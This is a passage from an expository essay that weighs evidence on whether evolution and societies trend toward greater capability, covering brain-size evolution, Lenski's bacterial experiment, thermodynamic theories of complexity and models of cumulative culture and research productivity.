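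Brains sometimes shrank even in primates. Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010), in *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, estimated that brain mass fell on 10 of 70 branches and relative brain mass on three. So few decreases favour a driven trend in the ancestor–descendant test. But the count is not independent evidence, because the team reconstructed the ancestral brains with a model that assumed a direction, after finding that it fitted better than one without. They also found that relative brain mass grew faster on three other primate branches than on the human one. This is compatible with the later figure of 23, which compares humans with mammals in general.

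*Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution* (Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues, 2020) covered more than 2,000 species of birds and dinosaurs and found no significant rise in brain size relative to body size during the transition from dinosaurs to birds. Many groups of birds reached higher ratios soon after the mass extinction 66 million years ago by evolving smaller bodies. Parrots, too, got their relatively large brains mainly by evolving smaller bodies. In crows and their relatives, both brain and body grew, but the brain grew faster. In moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, relative brain size fell sharply. A smaller body raises the ratio without adding neurons to the brain, so the ratio is weaker evidence of growing ability in parrots than in crows.

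### The human line

Human ancestors are the most famous case of growing brains. The earliest known skull that may belong to the human line, about seven million years old, held 360 to 370 millilitres, a little less than a chimpanzee's. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives averages of 446 millilitres for *Australopithecus afarensis*, 959 for *Homo erectus* and 1,499 for *Homo sapiens* in the last ice age. It also argues that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, which suggests a cause more general than luck in one lineage.

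Researchers still dispute whether the growth was steady. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body mass and how the species were related, and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later ones. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) grouped skulls from the broad lineage leading to humans into 100,000-year periods. It found that brain volume hardly changed from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, rose for half a million years, stayed level for another 800,000 and then rose again until about 10,000 years ago. If Gingerich is right, the best-known rise in intelligence on Earth included a period of 800,000 years in which brains did not grow.

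A larger brain didn't guarantee survival. Neanderthals had the fastest growth in brain size of the species whose trends Püschel and colleagues plotted, but they died out about 40,000 years ago. Species with small brains could also last a long time. *Homo naledi* lived about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 500 millilitres, and *Homo floresiensis* lived about 100,000 years ago and had a brain of 426 millilitres.

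Brain size is also an unreliable guide to what hominins could do. Tattersall and colleagues note that australopiths began to make stone tools without a matching increase in brain size. The average modern brain, at 1,330 millilitres, is about 11% smaller than the ice-age average, yet people with these smaller brains developed farming, writing and spaceflight.

Larger brains may still help lineages last. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out during the extinctions of roughly the past hundred thousand years. The living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar body size. The gap falls to 14% after a correction for shared ancestry, because much of it comes from which families happened to survive. This is a small example of the filter described earlier, which removes less capable lineages.

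### The energy a brain uses

Even if larger brains help, they use a lot of energy, which partly explains why most mammal orders show no trend toward them. The palaeontologist Ornella Bertrand, quoted in The Weather Network's *After killer asteroid, mammals got bigger before they got smarter*, says the brain uses 20% of the body's energy. That is about right for humans, whose brains make up only 2% of their body mass, so a gram of brain uses about ten times as much energy as an average gram of the body. The share is lower in most other mammals.

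Neurons signal by letting charged atoms flow across their membranes and then use energy to pump them back. A cell that responds faster and more accurately needs more of this flow, even when it is transmitting little information. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* found that even small increases in the information a single cell could transmit required a lot of extra energy.

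A brain should therefore shrink when food is scarce or when extra ability brings too little benefit. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, became isolated on a Mediterranean island with few predators and limited food. Its brain ended up half the size of those of similar animals with the same body mass. *Light enough to travel* reports that migratory bats, which must carry their brains on long flights, have relatively smaller brains than bats that do not migrate.

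Living on islands doesn't always lead to smaller brains. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared island birds with their closest mainland relatives in 110 cases and found that the island birds tended to have larger brains for their body size. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reports the same for a fox that became smaller on islands off California. Islands are the closest natural equivalent to an experiment that removes a lineage's enemies, and these findings suggest that isolation alone doesn't determine whether abilities grow or shrink. It also matters whether flexible behaviour is useful enough in the new surroundings to justify the energy a larger brain uses.

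### Twelve populations in flasks

In 1988 Richard Lenski began an experiment that comes close to testing whether a population would keep improving if its surroundings stayed the same, which fossils can't show. Twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from the same ancestor, live in flasks with a little glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later thaw and mix with newer bacteria in one flask to compare their growth rates. The ratio of those rates is the relative fitness, w, which is 1 for the ancestor.

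In 2013 Michael Wiser, Lenski and a colleague compared two descriptions of the first 50,000 generations. In both, improvement slows down. One has a ceiling:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431), where t is the number of generations.

Here fitness can approach 1.7007 but never exceed it. The other is a power law and has no ceiling:

w = (1 + bt)^a, with a = 0.0950 and b = 0.00515.

The power law fitted better than the curve with a ceiling. When the researchers fitted both to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling consistently predicted too little improvement.

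The two formulas' predictions differ more for later generations. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations.

| Generations | Gain predicted with a ceiling | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
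| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

All nine populations improved over the 20,000 generations, by slightly more than even the power law predicted. Wiser and colleagues explain the general slowing with a model in which a helpful mutation adds less when the bacterium is already well adapted, and helpful mutations in different cells compete.

Growth without a ceiling can still be extremely slow. Under the power law, fitness would reach twice the ancestor's after about 286,000 generations, or about 120 years of daily transfers. It would double again after about 420 million generations, or roughly 175,000 years.

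Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the first 50,000 generations using two measures of fitness. On both, a power law fitted slightly better than the curve with a ceiling. With fitness measured per generation, the power law explained 70.1% of the variation and the other curve 68.2%. Their power law, w = 1 + (0.000007t)^0.30, has a slightly different form from the earlier formula. The two give similar fitness at 60,000 generations, about 1.77 and 1.72, but at a billion generations theirs gives about 15 and the earlier one 4.3. The data favour continued improvement, but we can infer very little from them about how far it would go.

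All these figures measure fitness in a single constant environment, so they don't show that the bacteria can do more than their ancestor. *The stagnation paradox* stresses that high relative fitness doesn't even mean a population does better when grown alone. When grown separately, the evolved bacteria produced fewer but larger cells than the ancestor did.

After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid from the beginning and that none of the others could use. Fitness rose in every population the researchers could measure, but only this one so clearly added to what it could live on.

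### Abilities that lineages lose

Early in the experiment, all twelve populations also lost the ability to grow on ribose, a sugar that the flasks didn't contain.

Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues produced a more extreme loss in 1967. They put RNA from a virus called Qβ into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw material for new copies. After a short time they moved a drop into a fresh tube, and they repeated this at shorter and shorter intervals. The RNA no longer needed the virus's genes for making a protein coat and infecting bacteria. It only had to be recognisable to the enzyme, and shorter molecules took less time to copy. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It replicated much faster than its ancestor but could no longer infect bacteria.

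Parasites often become simpler too, because the host performs many of the functions they would otherwise need. Tapeworms have no gut and absorb food that the host has digested. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that lives in the human body, has about 580,000 base pairs of DNA, an eighth as many as *E. coli*. Myxozoans are relatives of jellyfish that live inside fish and other animals, and evolution has reduced some of them to a few cells. These lineages have been successful for a very long time, but they can stay this simple only while more complex hosts exist.

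Mexican cave fish still begin to grow eyes as embryos, but the eyes then degenerate. In permanent darkness, an eye and the brain tissue that supports it use energy but serve no purpose. Mutations that damage the eye also do no harm there, so they can accumulate even without any benefit. The sea squirt that digests part of its brain differs because each animal loses that tissue during its own life, while the species keeps the ability to build the larva's brain.

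Selection can't preserve an ability for a future need, but a planning intelligence could store a skill it wasn't using or write down how to recover it. Losses of ability in biological evolution are therefore better evidence about lineages shaped by selection than about lineages that plan ahead.

### Transitions and arms races

The best case for direction in evolution comes from a few large reorganisations. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named them the major transitions in 1995. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. A bacterium began living inside another cell and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy to nearly all complex cells. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi. Solitary insects gave rise to colonies, and primate groups gave rise to human societies with language.

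In most of these changes, units that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Many also brought a new way to store or pass on information. The larger wholes could do things their parts could not. Some multicellular animals can fly, for example, and human societies have built up a body of science.

The transitions are also hard to undo. A mitochondrion, for example, has lost most of the genes it would need to live alone, and although a fish can lose its eyes, its descendants are very unlikely to become free-living single cells again. In terms of the drunkard's walk, each transition moves the wall, so later random changes start from a higher minimum complexity. Complexity can therefore build up over billions of years without a steady push toward it in any lineage.

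Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to become more complex, and no evidence that they do. The order of the major transitions is little evidence of a general trend, because animals could not have appeared before the cells that compose them. Some of the transitions also seem to have been very unlikely. Complex cells apparently arose only once, after bacteria and their relatives had been evolving for well over a billion years, and most lineages of bacteria never made that change.

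Enemies could provide the steady pressure that the transitions lack. The biologist Geerat Vermeij studied fossil shells and argued that much of evolution is escalation, in which organisms respond to increasingly dangerous predators and competitors. Over roughly the past 200 million years, many sea snails evolved thicker shells, narrower openings and more spines, while crabs and fish evolved stronger claws and jaws. Healed cracks in fossil shells show that some snails survived attacks.

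The pressure on predator and prey is usually uneven. A snail that loses to a crab dies, while a crab that fails to open a snail only misses a meal. Vermeij therefore thought predators often evolve more in response to their own enemies than to their prey. Escalation also depends on plentiful food and energy, because thick shells and powerful claws take a lot of both to build.

Mammal brains fit this account fairly well. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022) reports that relative brain size at first fell after the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs, because bodies grew faster than brains as the survivors spread into a largely empty world. Millions of years later, several groups independently evolved much larger brains, which the paper attributes to fuller ecosystems and fiercer competition. But most animals that lived through the same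 period adapted to that competition without a trend toward larger brains.

### Why Earth is a biased sample

Our ancestry can't show whether evolution produces intelligence often or rarely, because anyone who studies the history of life belongs to a lineage that became intelligent. Suppose two universes have equally vast numbers of planets with life, and evolution produces observers on half of those planets in one universe and on one in a billion in the other. Observers in both will find that their ancestors became more and more intelligent, so we can't use our ancestry to work out which kind of universe we are in. Some philosophers think our existence favours a universe with many observers, but that argument doesn't depend on the fossil record.

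The bias affects some evidence much more than the rest. The human branch had to show large gains in ability, or nobody would be measuring it. Crows, parrots and octopuses are more informative, because humans could have evolved without them. Humans last shared an ancestor with crows more than 300 million years ago, and with octopuses more than 500 million years ago, so flexible problem-solving has evolved separately several times. Even this evidence is somewhat biased, since whatever made the planet suitable for one intelligent lineage, such as plentiful oxygen or a long period of stable climate, probably helped the others.

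Humans are the only species on Earth to have developed advanced technology, but this does not show that the last step is very unlikely. The first species to ask how likely that step is will always find itself alone, even if others would have followed within ten million years.

The physicist Brandon Carter saw the date when humans appeared as a further clue to how likely intelligence is to evolve. Life has existed for nearly four billion years, and Earth may stay habitable for about another billion before the brightening Sun makes it too hot. If intelligence usually appeared soon after life began, humans would be surprisingly late. Intelligence might instead require n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the last would come on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable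 period. That is halfway for one step and 80% of the way for four, which is close to when humans appeared. One date from one planet can't establish how many such steps there were, and a single process that usually takes about four billion years would produce much the same date.

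## Proposed laws of nature that favour growth

Earth's history would be a more reliable guide to other worlds if physics itself pushed organised systems toward greater capability. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system cannot fall, but order can build up in one place if more disorder appears elsewhere. The law allows a plant to grow or to rot, so it doesn't provide a general push toward capability. Several scientists have therefore proposed further principles to explain why order so often increases. These principles concern energy, heat, variety or information, so connecting any of them to what a system can do requires a further argument.

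### Selection for energy flow

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that organisms compete for available energy, meaning energy that can do work, and that a species that captures more of it for its own preservation will increase at the others' expense. If some energy is still unused, a species that can use it will spread without taking anything from its rivals, and the total flow through living things will rise. Organisms can also raise the flow by recycling matter faster. For example, he calculated that American farms produced enough food for 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year, the same amount of standing crop would feed twice as many.

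Lotka concluded that selection tends to make the flow of energy as large as is "compatible with the constraints", and admitted that the meaning of that phrase still had to be worked out. He warned that selection can act only on variants that arise. He thought it probable that suitable ones would appear sooner or later, but didn't derive this. He expected selection to favour the most economical organism where the energy supply is limited.

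Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, argues that Lotka's idea follows from the laws of physics. Physics does imply that every organism needs energy. But whether extra energy leads to more offspring depends on the organism and its surroundings, so a bear that eats twice as much will not necessarily have twice as many cubs.

In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton made the idea more precise. They imagined a pulley on which a falling basket of rocks lifts a basket of coal. A heavier load of coal wastes less energy but rises more slowly. Suppose the coal weighs a fraction x of what the rocks weigh, and the speed is proportional to the difference between the two weights. The useful power is then proportional to x(1 − x), which is greatest when x is 1/2 and half the energy is wasted. At 90% efficiency, the pulley delivers only 36% of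 its maximum power. Odum's maximum power principle is that the systems that prevail run near maximum power. The 50% figure depends on the assumption about speed. On a frictionless pulley that starts each trip from rest, the best load is about 62% of the weight of the rocks.

In *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, Hall and McWhirter (2023) defend the principle but acknowledge that Odum never really tested it and sometimes said that a direct test might be impossible. They cite a later survey of a mountain forest in Puerto Rico, which found, as the researchers had predicted, that net photosynthesis (what plants produce by photosynthesis minus what they burn in respiration) was highest at an intermediate elevation. But photosynthesis and respiration both fall with height there, and the difference between them can easily peak partway up the mountain even if selection never favoured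 power. Hall and McWhirter also list machines ranging from a Roman water mill of 3 horsepower to modern power stations of about 1.5 million. The list omits watches, radios and phones, which were invented over the same period and do new things with very little power.

Energy flow can also rise without any gain in ability. *Life's Energy and Information* (Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li, 2020) compared how much energy lizard populations use per square metre of land. A typical mainland population uses about 0.00002 watts. On islands, where lizards have few mammals to compete with, a population uses about 0.0003 watts, the same as a typical mammal population. Lotka would have expected this, since the lizards take up energy that mammals would otherwise use. But most of the fifteenfold rise is probably due to there being more lizards on the islands, and those lizards need not be able to do anything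 a mainland lizard can't.

### Watts per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson prefers to divide a system's energy flow by its mass. In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he calls the result energy rate density and proposes it as a measure of complexity. The Sun, for example, gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its energy rate density is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram.

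| System | Energy rate density (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| A plant | about 1 |
| A human body | about 2 |
| A human brain | about 20 |
| Human society | about 50 |
| A modern jet aircraft | up to about 3,000 |

Chaisson plots such values against the dates when each kind of system appeared, and finds a curve that rises more and more steeply over 14 billion years. The energy flows and masses are measured or estimated, but it is a conjecture that their ratio tracks complexity, and a further conjecture that selection for using energy well has driven the rise. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics*, a 2025 essay, lists Chaisson's theory among many recent claims of a trend toward greater energy throughput.

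Makarieva and colleagues dispute the part of the curve that covers life. Chaisson gave single-celled organisms about 0.1 watts per kilogram, less than he gave later plants. They say that number came from dividing the world's photosynthesis by the mass of all its plants, most of which is wood that uses hardly any energy. They calculate about 10 watts per kilogram for drifting single-celled ocean algae, the same as their figure for the human brain. Most forms of life fall between 1 and 10, with no consistent trend over evolution. They grant that warm-blooded animals, which use more energy than cold-blooded ones of the same size, may be more advanced in some respects.

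Chaisson claims only a general trend, with exceptions. But ocean algae are hard to treat as an exception, since they carry out about half the world's photosynthesis. *E. coli* growing in rich broth scores about twenty times higher than human society on his measure.

The value for society also depends on what counts as part of it. Chaisson divides 19 trillion watts by the mass of the world's people. Much of that energy runs through buildings, roads and machines, which together weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including their mass lowers society's figure to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, well below a plant's. A higher value also doesn't always mean greater capability. The jet at the bottom of the table uses far more energy per kilogram than a brain, but the brain can learn languages, plan a journey and help to design machines.

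Chaisson's curve would be a poor guide to a single lineage even if the measure were sound. He notes that the energy rate density of individual systems often rises for a while and then levels off. But in *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"* (2014), he sees no scientific reason for the overall curve to stop rising, because some other kind of system can take over. A civilisation could therefore stagnate for a billion years without contradicting the trend, as long as another system continued the rise.

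### Heat and order

In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England used standard statistical physics to derive how much heat anything that copies itself must release. If it makes copies at a rate g, and copies fall back into their ingredients at a rate δ, then

ln(g/δ) ≤ q/kT + Δs.

Here q is the heat released per copy, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and Δs is the change in the material's own entropy, measured in units of k. Suppose a molecule copies itself once an hour and a copy lasts four years on average. Then g/δ is about 35,000, and if Δs is zero, making each copy must release at least 10.5kT of heat.

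The inequality sets a minimum on the heat released by things that copy themselves quickly and last a long time. It doesn't follow that releasing more heat would help them, since a kettle releases far more heat than a bacterium but doesn't copy itself.

England's more ambitious idea, which he named dissipative adaptation in 2015, is partly a conjecture. Matter that absorbs energy from an outside source, such as light, can cross a barrier into a new arrangement. If it then gives off the energy as heat, it is unlikely to return to the old one. After many such steps, it may tend to end up in arrangements that were good at absorbing that kind of energy. England and his colleagues found such states in some computer models of chemical reactions, but not all. They also found that driven matter can settle into calmer states. In a 2021 experiment, a group of small flapping robots inside a ring fell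 into orderly patterns of movement that kept their random jostling low. Both kinds of order can arise without the molecules or robots responding to anything except the forces already acting on them.

Lineweaver (2025) argues in *Beyond the Second Law* that Darwinian evolution is a tendency for entropy production to increase as life finds more ways to use free energy. He offers this as an alternative to Gould's wall of minimum complexity. Using a broader range of energy sources is much closer to capability than using more energy in total, because each new source gives a lineage something else to live on, as citrate did for one population of Lenski's bacteria.

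Hall and McWhirter object that selection depends on the useful energy an organism absorbs and spends on survival and reproduction, and that the entropy it produces is incidental. A wildfire turns a forest into heat much faster than a deer does, but a deer that wasted energy like a fire would starve. *What did Lotka really say?* adds that Lotka's principle can be turned into one about entropy only under strict extra conditions.

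Irwin (2026), in *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, combines the second law with the principle of least action, which he takes to mean that energy disperses along the most effective path available. He argues that complexity arises locally because it helps energy disperse. Irwin calls his version of the principle simplified, and says that the tendency toward organisation "does not derive from any fundamental law of nature". Physicists can use the principle of least action to calculate the path of a ball once they know the forces on it. They have no comparable calculation that predicts a world with mammals rather than one with only lizards.

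### Complexity without selection

McShea, whose tests distinguish driven trends from passive ones, has also proposed a law that requires neither selection nor a supply of energy. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that wherever there is variation and inheritance, diversity and complexity will rise on average unless something opposes them. They call this the zero-force evolutionary law. By complexity they mean only how many kinds of parts something has, or how much its parts differ, whether or not the differences are useful. For example, the pickets in a new fence are all alike, but over the years one loses its paint, another cracks and a third starts to rot.

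Suppose an animal has two identical segments, and each independently grows or shrinks by one unit per generation at random. After t generations, the average squared difference between them is 2t, so the typical difference is about 14 units after 100 generations and 141 after 10,000. If the same genes control both segments, they will tend to change together and may never differ in size.

Leonore Fleming and McShea tested the law in 2013 on fruit flies kept in laboratories, where mutants can survive that would soon die in the wild. The mutants were on average more complex than normal flies, as the law predicts. But a fly with one normal wing and one crumpled wing counts as more complex because it has more kinds of part, even though it flies less well. The law may help to explain where new abilities come from, since variety gives selection more to act on, but most of the variety it predicts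 would be useless or harmful.

### Functional information

A measure that ignores usefulness will miss most of what people mean by capability. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed one that takes it into account, called functional information. Suppose F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as the one in question. Its functional information, in bits, is

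I = −log₂ F.

An RNA strand of ten bases has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of these bind to a target at least as well as a given strand does, then F is 1/1,024 and the strand has 10 bits. A strand that binds better than all the others has 20 bits, the most possible for that length.

Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues (2023) propose in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* that a system's functional information increases when many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply this to stars and minerals as well as to life. For a mineral, the function may simply be staying intact.

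The best evidence comes from cases where researchers can measure the function. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* describes how Szostak selected RNA strands that bound to a target, mutated the best ones and repeated the process. Their functional information climbed toward the theoretical maximum. In a computer simulation by Hazen and Szostak, evolving algorithms also gained functional information, sometimes in sudden jumps. It is nearly true by definition that selection has this effect. If better performance is rarer and selection keeps the better performers, the fraction of possible configurations that perform at least as well (F) must fall, and functional information (I) must rise.

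Earlier work on digital organisms reached a similar result for the information a genome stores about its environment. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) argued that selection forces this information to increase in a fixed environment. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) found that selection acts strongly on this information, but pointed to past extinctions as a sign that it may not always have increased. When conditions change, some of the information a genome has stored about them becomes useless.

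The extension to the whole universe is a conjecture and hard to test. Wong and colleagues suggest that graphene, a form of carbon, might build up on Saturn's moon Titan because it stores hydrogen that could help renew the moon's methane. NASA's Dragonfly mission may be able to look for it. But graphene can form from acetylene in a laboratory, so finding it on Titan wouldn't establish that it built up through selection for storing hydrogen.

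The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she could see no objective way to test the law. Hazen conceded that nobody can calculate the functional information of most objects, even a single cell. He compared this to the asteroid belt, whose motions are too complicated to calculate exactly but predictable enough for spacecraft to fly through. The comparison makes the law seem easier to test than it is, because astronomers can check an approximate orbit against the asteroid's observed position, whereas nobody has a measured value for a cell to check an estimate against. In Preposterous Universe's *Michael Wong on Information, Function, and the Origin of Life*, the physicist Sean Carroll says the proposal falls short of what we would normally call a law. Others have accepted it, and *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a 2026 review, includes it among the principles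 of biology.

Another critic, Root-Bernstein, objected that the proposal overlooks how common simple organisms are, and that complexity evolves like any other trait. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answer that some systems, such as minerals, may approach a limit, and that bacteria look simple only when we view each cell on its own. Most bacteria live in communities that share nutrients and divide up tasks. They add that the functional information of the biosphere as a whole has clearly increased. That may be right, but it is a much weaker claim than one about lineages, because the biosphere can gain functions while most of its lineages gain none.

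Functional information is also always relative to a function, and can rise while a system's range of abilities shrinks. Spiegelman's RNA, for example, became so good at getting copied that few sequences of its length could have matched it, even as it lost the ability to infect bacteria. Wong and colleagues accept that functions not under selection may decline, and that selection for small size or rapid copying can remove some functions. Cancer is another example, because a tumour's cells may get better at persisting until they kill the body they depend on. Some researchers think that selection among these cells works in the way Wong and colleagues describe, and *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* warns that the word "function" can mislead in such cases.

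Wong and colleagues also suggest that there is selection for novelty itself, which favours systems that can keep developing new functions. Flight, for instance, gave several groups of animals new ways to find food and escape. A lineage under lasting selection of this kind would widen its range of abilities and so become more capable in the full sense. But Wong and colleagues expect this selection only while many useful configurations remain untried, and they say that evolution may slow when an environment hardly changes. They also mention humanity's "flirtations with self-inflicted collapse" as a possible reason to doubt that inventiveness always helps.

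### All the energy there is, or only enough

Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, contrast the view that life evolves to use all the energy its environment offers with the view that it uses only as much as it needs to live well. They think the second view is probably right, but call for more work.

Kopparapu and colleagues base their case on how little energy people seem to need. One analysis they cite found that human well-being may peak at about 75 gigajoules per person a year. At that level, 30 billion people would use 2,250 exajoules a year, which solar panels on 8.9% of Earth's land could supply. Their threshold for a Type I civilisation is all the sunlight that reaches the planet, about 2,200 times that amount.

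Yet humanity already used about 75 gigajoules per person in 2022, and its total use has kept growing. This is partly because energy is shared so unevenly that billions of people still have too little. But the average American uses almost four times the supposed optimum, so people don't reliably stop at what they need. That average has fallen since the 1970s, though, so use per person doesn't always keep rising.

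Life as a whole uses little of the energy available to it. After more than three billion years of evolution, photosynthesis captures about 3 × 10¹⁴ watts, less than 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, based on Makarieva and colleagues' figures. Lotka's principle allows for constraints, and a lack of water and nutrients is among them. But this makes the principle compatible with life using nearly all of the energy around it or hardly any.

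A society whose members all have enough may leave surplus energy unused, unless the kind of competition described earlier lets one group use it to multiply. Even then, the surplus may only support more people who are no more capable than their ancestors, as happened with the island lizards.

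## Knowledge that builds on itself, in human societies and in AI research

Extra people can make a society more capable because people learn from one another. No one person could invent a sailing ship from nothing. Shipwrights start with what earlier shipwrights worked out, add an improvement or two, and teach the result to their apprentices. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, and it explains how humans went from stone tools to spacecraft without larger brains. But every generation has to learn its skills again, and a society loses a skill when its learners forget more than they add.

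### How a population keeps or loses a skill

The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes both outcomes with one equation. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them end up worse than their teacher, because a finished fishing net doesn't reveal every step of how to make it. A few do better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

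Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here α is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. A larger population helps because the best of 1,000 copies will probably be better than the best of 100. Variation helps too, so a group whose members make different mistakes learns faster than a group whose members all make the same mistake.

A skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The threshold is about 230 learners for a fairly simple skill with α/β = 6, and about 1,700 for a harder one with α/β = 8. If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the simple skill keeps improving at about half its former rate, while the harder one begins to decline.

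Henrich used the model to explain the history of Tasmania, where he puts the number of learners at about 800. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. The people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the past 3,500 years. Stone tools gradually improved over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

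Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up these tools because they weren't worth the effort in a cold, wet climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place, fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

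Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. They accept only the loss of bone points as certain. People made these by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make, so a shortage of skilled teachers can't easily explain why they stopped making the points. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex culture, such as environmental risk. Only two found that larger populations had more complex culture, and neither took account of specialists, who are more common in larger societies and get better at a craft because they practise it more.

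Their main theoretical objection is that people in small societies rarely all copy the most skilled person. Children learn many skills mostly from their parents, and in computer simulations where everyone does this, or where everyone copies the most common practice, population size makes no difference to skill. Both are extreme cases. Suppose instead that some learners copy the most skilled person while the rest copy a parent, and that both groups lose the same amount of skill in copying. Skill in the long run then depends on how many people copy the most skilled person. If only one learner in five does, the population has to be about five times as large to keep the same skill as when everyone does. Population size therefore still matters, but many small societies would be too small to maintain that skill.

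The Tasmanian record is weak evidence for the model because the one loss that both sides accept is of a fairly easy skill. Difficult skills can also disappear from very large populations. In the second century BC or soon after, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that calculated the positions of the Sun and Moon. Nothing as complex survives from the next thousand years, although tens of millions of people lived around the Mediterranean. The relevant population is the people learning a particular craft, and for this one there may never have been more than a few dozen.

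In Henrich's model, α measures how much skill is lost on average in copying, and β measures how much the copies vary. Writing lowers α, because a learner can compare a copy with the text. When a computer copies a file exactly, both α and β are zero, so the skill stays the same. A lineage that copies its knowledge perfectly will not lose it, but can improve only by deliberately looking for something new.

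### Why discoveries get harder

Economists describe that search with an idea production function:

dA/dt = d × S^l × A^p.

A is the level of knowledge, S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and d is a constant. The exponent l measures the returns to extra effort. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 1/2, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent p measures how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. It is higher when old discoveries help with new ones, as calculus helped physicists, and lower, or even negative, when the easy discoveries have already been made.

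Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, d × S^l × A^(p − 1). If p is below 1, a fixed number of researchers will produce a smaller and smaller percentage gain each year.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured the size of this effect. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning. There were about 21 doublings, so each one took roughly 14% more researchers than the last. If l is 1, that makes p about 0.8.

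The decline is much steeper in the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the research effort, halves about every 13 years. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, but productivity growth did not speed up. With l equal to 1, these results imply a p of about −2.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rounds the 4.3% estimate to 4% for its forecasts.

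If a civilisation has a constant number of researchers, its knowledge grows in proportion to t^(1/(1 − p)), where t is time. That is about the fifth power of time with the p for chips, but roughly the cube root with the p for the whole economy. In the second case, a society that took 1,000 years to reach some level of knowledge would need about 7,600 more to double it. As with Lenski's bacteria, improvement would never stop, but it would become extremely slow.

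Knowledge can keep growing at a steady rate if the number of researchers, S, keeps rising. When S grows by n% a year, knowledge eventually grows by l × n/(1 − p)% a year. With n at 4.3 and the economy's value of p, that is about 1.4%. But researchers can't make up a growing share of the population forever, and if the population also stops growing, so does S.

### When knowledge supplies the researchers

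Knowledge can also increase the number of people looking for more of it. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and some of them invented things. If S is proportional to A, the production function becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(l + p),

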